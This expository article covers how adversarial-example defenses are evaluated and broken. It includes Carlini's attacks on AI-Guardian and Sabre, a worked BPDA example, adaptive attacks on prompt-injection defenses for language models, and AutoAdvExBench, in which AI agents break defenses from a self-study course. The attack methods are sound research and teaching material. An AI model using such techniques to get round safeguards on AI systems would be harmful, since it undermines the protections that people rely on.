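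Croce and colleagues also invited people to submit adaptive attacks, which they found were most needed for defenses like k-Winners-Take-All. AutoAttack had lowered the accuracy of one k-Winners-Take-All model from a reported 52.4% to 18.5%, but one of its attacks, Square Attack, had done suspiciously better than the gradient-based ones. Restarting Square Attack 30 times lowered accuracy to 7.4%. AutoAttack now prints a warning when Square Attack lowers accuracy by more than 0.2 points beyond the other attacks.

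Tramèr and colleagues argued that no automated tool can test defenses comprehensively. Croce and Hein, who created AutoAttack, had tested it on four of the same thirteen defenses, and it only partly succeeded against two that the adaptive attacks broke completely. It also can't be applied directly to detectors. Croce and Hein never claimed otherwise, and called automated and adaptive attacks complementary. A low score on a standard test is enough to reject a defense, and the test is an easy way to compare similar models. The dispute is over how much a high score proves, which so far is very little for an unusual defense.

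### Whether practice improved

In *Are adversarial example defenses improving?*, Carlini (2020) wrote that he had expected the answer to be "undeniably", but the defenses were failing for the same reasons as in 2018, mostly because they made gradient descent difficult. Several papers had argued at length that their defenses did not do this. Carlini did see progress, in that authors now tried to break their own defenses and all thirteen teams had released their code or shared it on request.

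Carlini suggested three causes. Good evaluations are hard, especially for people without a background in security. Each of the big conferences was getting 50 to 100 defense papers, too many for the qualified reviewers, so some bad ones got through by luck. And researchers who have spent six months on a defense gain nothing by breaking it, because conferences rarely publish negative results. Better guidance helps with the first cause and perhaps the second, but not the third. Carlini did not answer his own question.

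Two years later, *Evaluating the Adversarial Robustness of Adaptive Test-time Defenses* (Croce, Gowal and colleagues, 2022) examined nine defenses that run an optimization each time they classify an image, for instance to clean it up first. All nine were less robust than their papers had reported, and the figures for four fell by more than half. One fell from 51% to 3.7% and another from 70% to 34%. Five of the nine had been added to a model that was already robust, and none of the five made it more robust. One defense made classification 518 times slower. In its paper, the single-step attack FGSM had often beaten PGD, which the 2019 checklist lists as a sign of a faulty evaluation.

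Some of the errors came from the standard tools. Three of the teams had run AutoAttack on the model without its defense, then tried the resulting images on the defended version. But AutoAttack returns the original image when it fails, so most of the images they tested were unmodified. In one case, using properly altered images lowered accuracy from 60.9% to 52.2%, below the 53.9% of the model without the defense. Croce and colleagues added steps to the 2019 checklist for such defenses but couldn't offer a standard test, because the best attack differed from case to case.

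The clearest failures were in defenses published at the IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy, a leading security conference. One of these, AI-Guardian (2023), covers part of each image with a secret pattern before classifying it. The 2019 guidance requires checking that such a secret is safe from an attacker who queries the system, but AI-Guardian's inventors had not done this. In *A LLM Assisted Exploitation of AI-Guardian*, Carlini (2023) changed one pixel at a time. If the scores stayed the same, the pattern covered that pixel. This takes 785 queries for a 28-by-28 image. He then recovered the rest of the secret using code that GPT-4 wrote on his instructions. The inventors had claimed 98% robustness, but the attack could force a label of his choice 92% of the time and reduced the official model's accuracy to 0%.

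The reviewers should have been suspicious of the published results, in which attacks reportedly succeeded less than 30% of the time at ε = 2, twice the full range of pixel values.

The next year the same conference accepted Sabre, the defense with the misused BPDA. Its paper claimed robustness to adaptive attacks, but its inventors told Carlini they meant choosing the best of several existing attacks for each image. They said that designing an attack for Sabre was outside the paper's scope. They also agreed that 93% accuracy at ε = 0.5 was impossible in theory, but said an attack might not find the necessary changes. That is a poor argument for the figure, because an attacker can turn any image solid gray at that ε without searching.

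By early June 2024 the defense had gone through three more versions, and each time Carlini cut its accuracy on CIFAR-10 to 4% or less with a small change to the code. On the last version, PGD raised accuracy to 100%, so he reversed the attack by negating the step size.

When Carlini gave GPT-4 the publicly available 2019 checklist and directed it to the relevant results in the Sabre paper, it identified two impossible claims. In *(yet another) Broken Adversarial Example Defense at IEEE S&P 2024* (Carlini, 2024), he guessed that people don't realize how hard the problem is. Reviewers often don't ask for an expert when they receive a defense, though they would for a proof of a famous conjecture.

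These cases don't show how often defenses fail across the field. Carlini chose AI-Guardian partly because it was "obviously insecure", and Sabre's own figures also showed that it was weak. The groups of thirteen and nine were picked to cover different ideas, not at random. The best evidence that guidance changed anything is the spread of adaptive attacks, but about a third of defense papers already included one in 2018, so the 2019 paper can explain only part of that spread. Evidence that the attacks themselves got better is harder to find.

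Defenses for language models have repeated the pattern. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and Sitawarin (2025) broke twelve recent defenses, most of which had seemed almost unbreakable in their original tests. *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) also reports much weaker protection against adaptive attacks than against fixed ones.

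## The self-study repository: broken defenses as exercises

Carlini and Kurakin published their *Self-study course in evaluating adversarial robustness* in 2020. It is available from Google Research's GitHub account as google-research/selfstudy-adversarial-robustness. Learners attack the defenses themselves, whereas the thirteen case studies that Tramèr and colleagues published the same year let a reader follow an expert's attack from start to finish.

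### What a learner receives

DARPA noted in its 2021 announcement that the repository's "test dummies" are not meant to be state-of-the-art defenses. The learner examines one and evaluates it properly, which in practice means building an attack that works.

*AutoAdvExBench* (Carlini, Rando and colleagues, 2025) gives a fuller description and uses 24 implementations from the course to test AI agents. Carlini co-wrote both the paper and the course, so the account is close to first-hand. All 24 are real defenses from the research literature, in code that Carlini and Kurakin rewrote to be "as simple and easy to analyze as possible". Carlini, Rando and colleagues compare them to homework and to capture-the-flag contests, in which security students break into deliberately vulnerable programs.

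The 24 implementations are probably twelve defenses in two versions each. The benchmark's March 2025 preprint lists them as numbers 0 to 23, with the clean accuracy of each. Eleven pairs have identical clean accuracy to three decimal places. One pair is 0 and 1, and the numbers in the other ten are 11 apart. For example, 2 and 13 both have 87.5%, and 3 and 14 both have 76.3%. The remaining two implementations, 12 and 23, are also 11 apart but differ slightly in accuracy, at 91.4% and 89.9%. Carlini and colleagues don't explain the pattern. When they collected defenses from research code, they sometimes included a second version written for a different software framework, and the course may contain similar duplicates.

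Neither DARPA nor the benchmark team names the defenses in the course, or says whether learners get sample solutions or how the course scores an attack. Robust accuracy, which the benchmark uses, would be the obvious measure.

### The teaching aim

Draper said in the 2021 announcement that people often trust a system because it has been "tested by a skilled evaluator with the right tools and data". Armory, ART and the datasets provided the tools and data, and the course was meant to teach the skill. Draper wanted the course to give "the GARD community" hands-on experience, so that researchers would understand how their own ideas work and avoid common mistakes that weaken a defense.

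This suggests that DARPA had in mind the people who build defenses as well as those who test them. GARD kept the two groups apart, but a builder who can attack competently will spot a bad idea before a separate team has to. The course dates from the year before DARPA released the toolkit, and it is less clear whether Carlini and Kurakin wrote it for GARD.

### Why practice on something already broken

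When learners attack a defense known to be broken, they know that adversarial examples exist, so if they find none, the attack is at fault and they should try again. Zimmermann and colleagues get the same certainty by planting adversarial examples in the defense under test. However, their method checks one attack on one defense, while the course is meant to make people better at designing attacks.

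Simple code helps in a similar way, because when the code is only a few dozen readable lines, a failed attack usually means that the learner has misunderstood the idea behind the defense. In a large research codebase, the cause could just as easily be an image loaded in the wrong format.

Exercises in which every defense is broken can't teach an evaluator when to stop looking for an attack. Someone who knows that a defense is broken will keep looking until an attack works, but an evaluator facing a new defense doesn't know whether there is anything left to find. Deciding when to stop is a large part of the job, and most of the mistaken evaluations of the past decade stopped too early. To teach that judgment, the repository would need to include a few robust models without labeling them, and DARPA's description doesn't mention any.

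### A worked example

The following exercise is an illustration and does not come from the repository. A classifier looks at an image with only two pixel values, x₁ and x₂, each between 0 and 1. The defense first rounds each value to the nearest 0.1, a step written q, and then computes a score:

s(x) = q(x₁) − q(x₂)

A positive score means class A and a negative score means class B. The image is x = (0.56, 0.44), and the attacker may change each value by up to ε = 0.12.

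The defense rounds the image to (0.6, 0.4), so the score is 0.2 and the label is A. A learner might begin with FGSM. The rounding makes the gradient zero, so FGSM returns the image unchanged and the defense appears perfect.

Two of the sanity tests from the 2019 guidance show that something is wrong. If the learner raises ε to 1, which allows any image, FGSM still changes nothing. Random guessing also does better than the gradient. About one in 27 random changes within the original limit flips the label, so at least one of a hundred guesses will succeed about 98% of the time.

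The remedy is BPDA, which here means ignoring the rounding when computing the gradient. Without rounding, the score would be x₁ − x₂, and its gradient is (1, −1). To lower the score, the attacker should therefore reduce x₁ and increase x₂:

(0.56 − 0.12, 0.44 + 0.12) = (0.44, 0.56)

The real defense rounds this to (0.4, 0.6). The score is now −0.2 and the label flips to B.

The rounding does protect this image a little, over a narrow range of ε. The two values start only 0.12 apart, so with no defense, any ε above 0.06 is enough for an attack to succeed. With rounding, the attacker needs slightly more than 0.11. At ε = 0.1, for example, the furthest the attacker can push the values past each other is (0.46, 0.54), which rounds to (0.5, 0.5), a tie. FGSM gives the same result at ε = 0.1, where no attack can produce a negative score, as at ε = 0.12, where an easy attack can.

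### The exercises as a test of AI agents

The best-documented use of the course is as a benchmark for AI agents, which here means language models that can read files, run code, look at the result and decide what to do next. Carlini and colleagues wanted to know whether such agents could break published defenses without help, and whether their performance on the exercises would accurately reflect that ability.

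They needed real defenses for comparison, so they started with 612,495 papers and filtered them, first automatically and then by hand, down to 211 that described sufficiently different defenses and had public code. Most of that code still would not run after a few hours of effort, usually because it relied on outdated libraries or lacked instructions. They got the defenses from 46 papers working, which gave them 51 implementations to compare with the 24 from the course.

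For each defense, the agent gets the source code, the perturbation bound and 1,000 images, and must return an altered version of every image. The bound is ε = 8/255 for CIFAR-10 and for ImageNet, a large collection of photographs. For MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, it is 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1. An attack succeeds if the model's accuracy on the altered images (robust accuracy) falls below half its accuracy on the originals (clean accuracy).

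Simply asking a language model to write an attack got nowhere. Three leading models of the time, given the paper and the code, broke no defenses at all, even with eight attempts each. Letting them run their code and fix the errors, up to 30 times per defense, produced at most three successes per model. Carlini and colleagues then built an agent that works through the task in four steps, modeled on the way a human expert would do it:

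1. Run the defended model on an image and obtain a probability for each class.
2. Make the whole computation differentiable, so that it has a gradient. The rounding example is a problem of this kind.
3. Try FGSM, to check that the gradient points in a useful direction.
4. Extend FGSM into an iterated attack such as PGD, and return the images it produces.

The same five researchers presented updated results at the ICML conference in July 2025. Carlini, Debenedetti and colleagues (2025), in *AutoAdvExBench*, give these success rates:

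| Agent | Course defenses | Defenses in research code |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 75% | 13% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 79% | 30% |
| Best combination of agents | 87% | 37% |

With 24 exercises, the difference between 75% and 79% is one defense. If the exercises are twelve defenses in two versions each, the left-hand column contains even less independent evidence than it seems to. But the versions are not interchangeable. In the preprint, Claude 3.5 Sonnet narrowly broke number 9, reducing accuracy to 42.0% against a threshold of 42.9%, but produced no valid attack on its apparent counterpart, number 20.

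These 2025 results probably understate what agents can do now. The project's public results table, *Traces for Automatic Exploitation of Adversarial Example Defenses*, covers only the models in the preprint, the newest of which is Claude 3.7 Sonnet. *Claudini* (2026) reports that by March 2026 agents were inventing attack algorithms that beat the best existing ones against language models. Tramèr and colleagues' argument that no automated tool can test every defense was about fixed attacks, so it doesn't cover an agent that writes a new attack for each defense.

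### Where the difficulty of real code lies

The benchmark team attributes the gap between the two columns to the difficulty of real code. As evidence, the preprint reports that Claude 3.7 Sonnet, its best agent on research code, completed the first step for 31 of the 51 real implementations, the second for 22, the third for 13 and the fourth for 11. Half of its 40 failures therefore came at the first step, before it had begun any attack. Old code was a particular problem, and no model broke any of the 16 defenses that used the first version of TensorFlow, a programming library that Google had since redesigned. The agents kept calling functions that didn't exist in that version.

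The later failures are closer to what the course is meant to teach. The agent failed at the second step on nine defenses, mostly because they contained an operation with no usable gradient and no simple substitute. Another nine had a gradient, but it didn't lead to adversarial examples. In one case the agent replaced an operation's gradient with the sum of the input pixels. The code runs because the sum isn't zero, but the sum gives no information about which pixels to raise and which to lower. In the rounding example, a gradient with the same value for both pixels would move them in the same direction, to (0.44, 0.32) or (0.68, 0.56), and the label would stay A either way. Carlini and colleagues found that when a defense had obfuscated gradients of this kind, the agent never worked out the right fix.

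Part of the gap comes from the defenses themselves rather than their code. Every exercise is breakable by design, but some of the real defenses are forms of adversarial training, which does work to a degree. TRADES, a well-known variant, has 85.4% clean accuracy in the preprint, so an attack counts as successful only if it brings accuracy below half that, 42.7%. Adversarial training usually keeps about 50% accuracy at this bound, so a perfect evaluator would report an accurate figure for TRADES and get no credit. The best agents reduced accuracy to between 57% and 62% on TRADES and three similar defenses, which is fairly close to a correct evaluation even though all four count as failures.

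Leaving out the TensorFlow defenses also narrows the gap. Claude 3.7 Sonnet broke 13 of the 24 course defenses (54%) and 11 of the 51 real ones (about 22%). All 11 were among the 35 real defenses that did not use TensorFlow, so its success rate on those was 31%. Removing the adversarially trained models would raise that rate further. The remaining gap is still considerable, but the full gap between 54% and 22% is larger than the effect of untidy code alone.

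Some exercises are hard despite their simple code. None of the six agent set-ups in the preprint broke numbers 4, 10, 15 or 21, which form two of the apparent pairs. If the versions in each pair share an idea, the agents probably failed because of that idea rather than the code, since they had little trouble with the code of most other exercises.

### What this implies for human learners

At least for these agents, scores on the exercises poorly predict scores on research code. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had fewer successes than its predecessor on the course (13 versus 18) but more on the real defenses (11 versus either six or nine, since the preprint gives both figures for the older model). That reversal should worry anyone using the course to certify evaluators.

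It's a weaker argument against using the course to teach. The exercises separate reasoning about a defense from the work of getting it to run, and beginners are better off learning these one at a time. A graduate student who has trouble with an old library can look up its documentation or ask whoever wrote the code, and most have had years of practice at this before they attack a defense. The agents of early 2025 often got stuck getting code to run, so the gap may be much smaller for people.

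Five specialists in the field got the code working for fewer than a quarter of their 211 candidate papers, and the benchmark left out the rest. Its 51 real defenses are therefore easier to run than most of the candidates. A learner who moves from the course to a new paper may spend the first week getting its code to run, which no exercise prepared them for.

Two other results from the preprint bear loosely on teaching. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's successes rose from three to at least 24 across both sets when the task was broken into the four steps, which fits the view that a sound procedure matters. But the four-step agent also had better tools and regular checks on its progress, so the improvement can't be attributed to the procedure alone. And when Carlini and colleagues gave the agents a published attack on the defense they were facing, the success rate hardly changed. Draper's case for hands-on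 practice rests on the similar idea that reading about an attack doesn't teach anyone to carry one out. But a language model's failure to use a paper is weak evidence about students, who can take time to think about what they read.

There appears to be no direct evidence that the self-study course makes people better at evaluating defenses. The Pentagon's office for operational testing promoted it outside GARD in May 2022, posting DARPA's description of the repository on its own website and encouraging researchers to use it. But neither DARPA nor the benchmark team reports how many researchers have worked through it or how their later evaluations compared with those of other researchers. A small trial could test whether the course helps by having half of a class take it while the other half spends the same time reading the 2019 guidance. Both halves would then attack the same unfamiliar defenses,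 including one or two that hold up.
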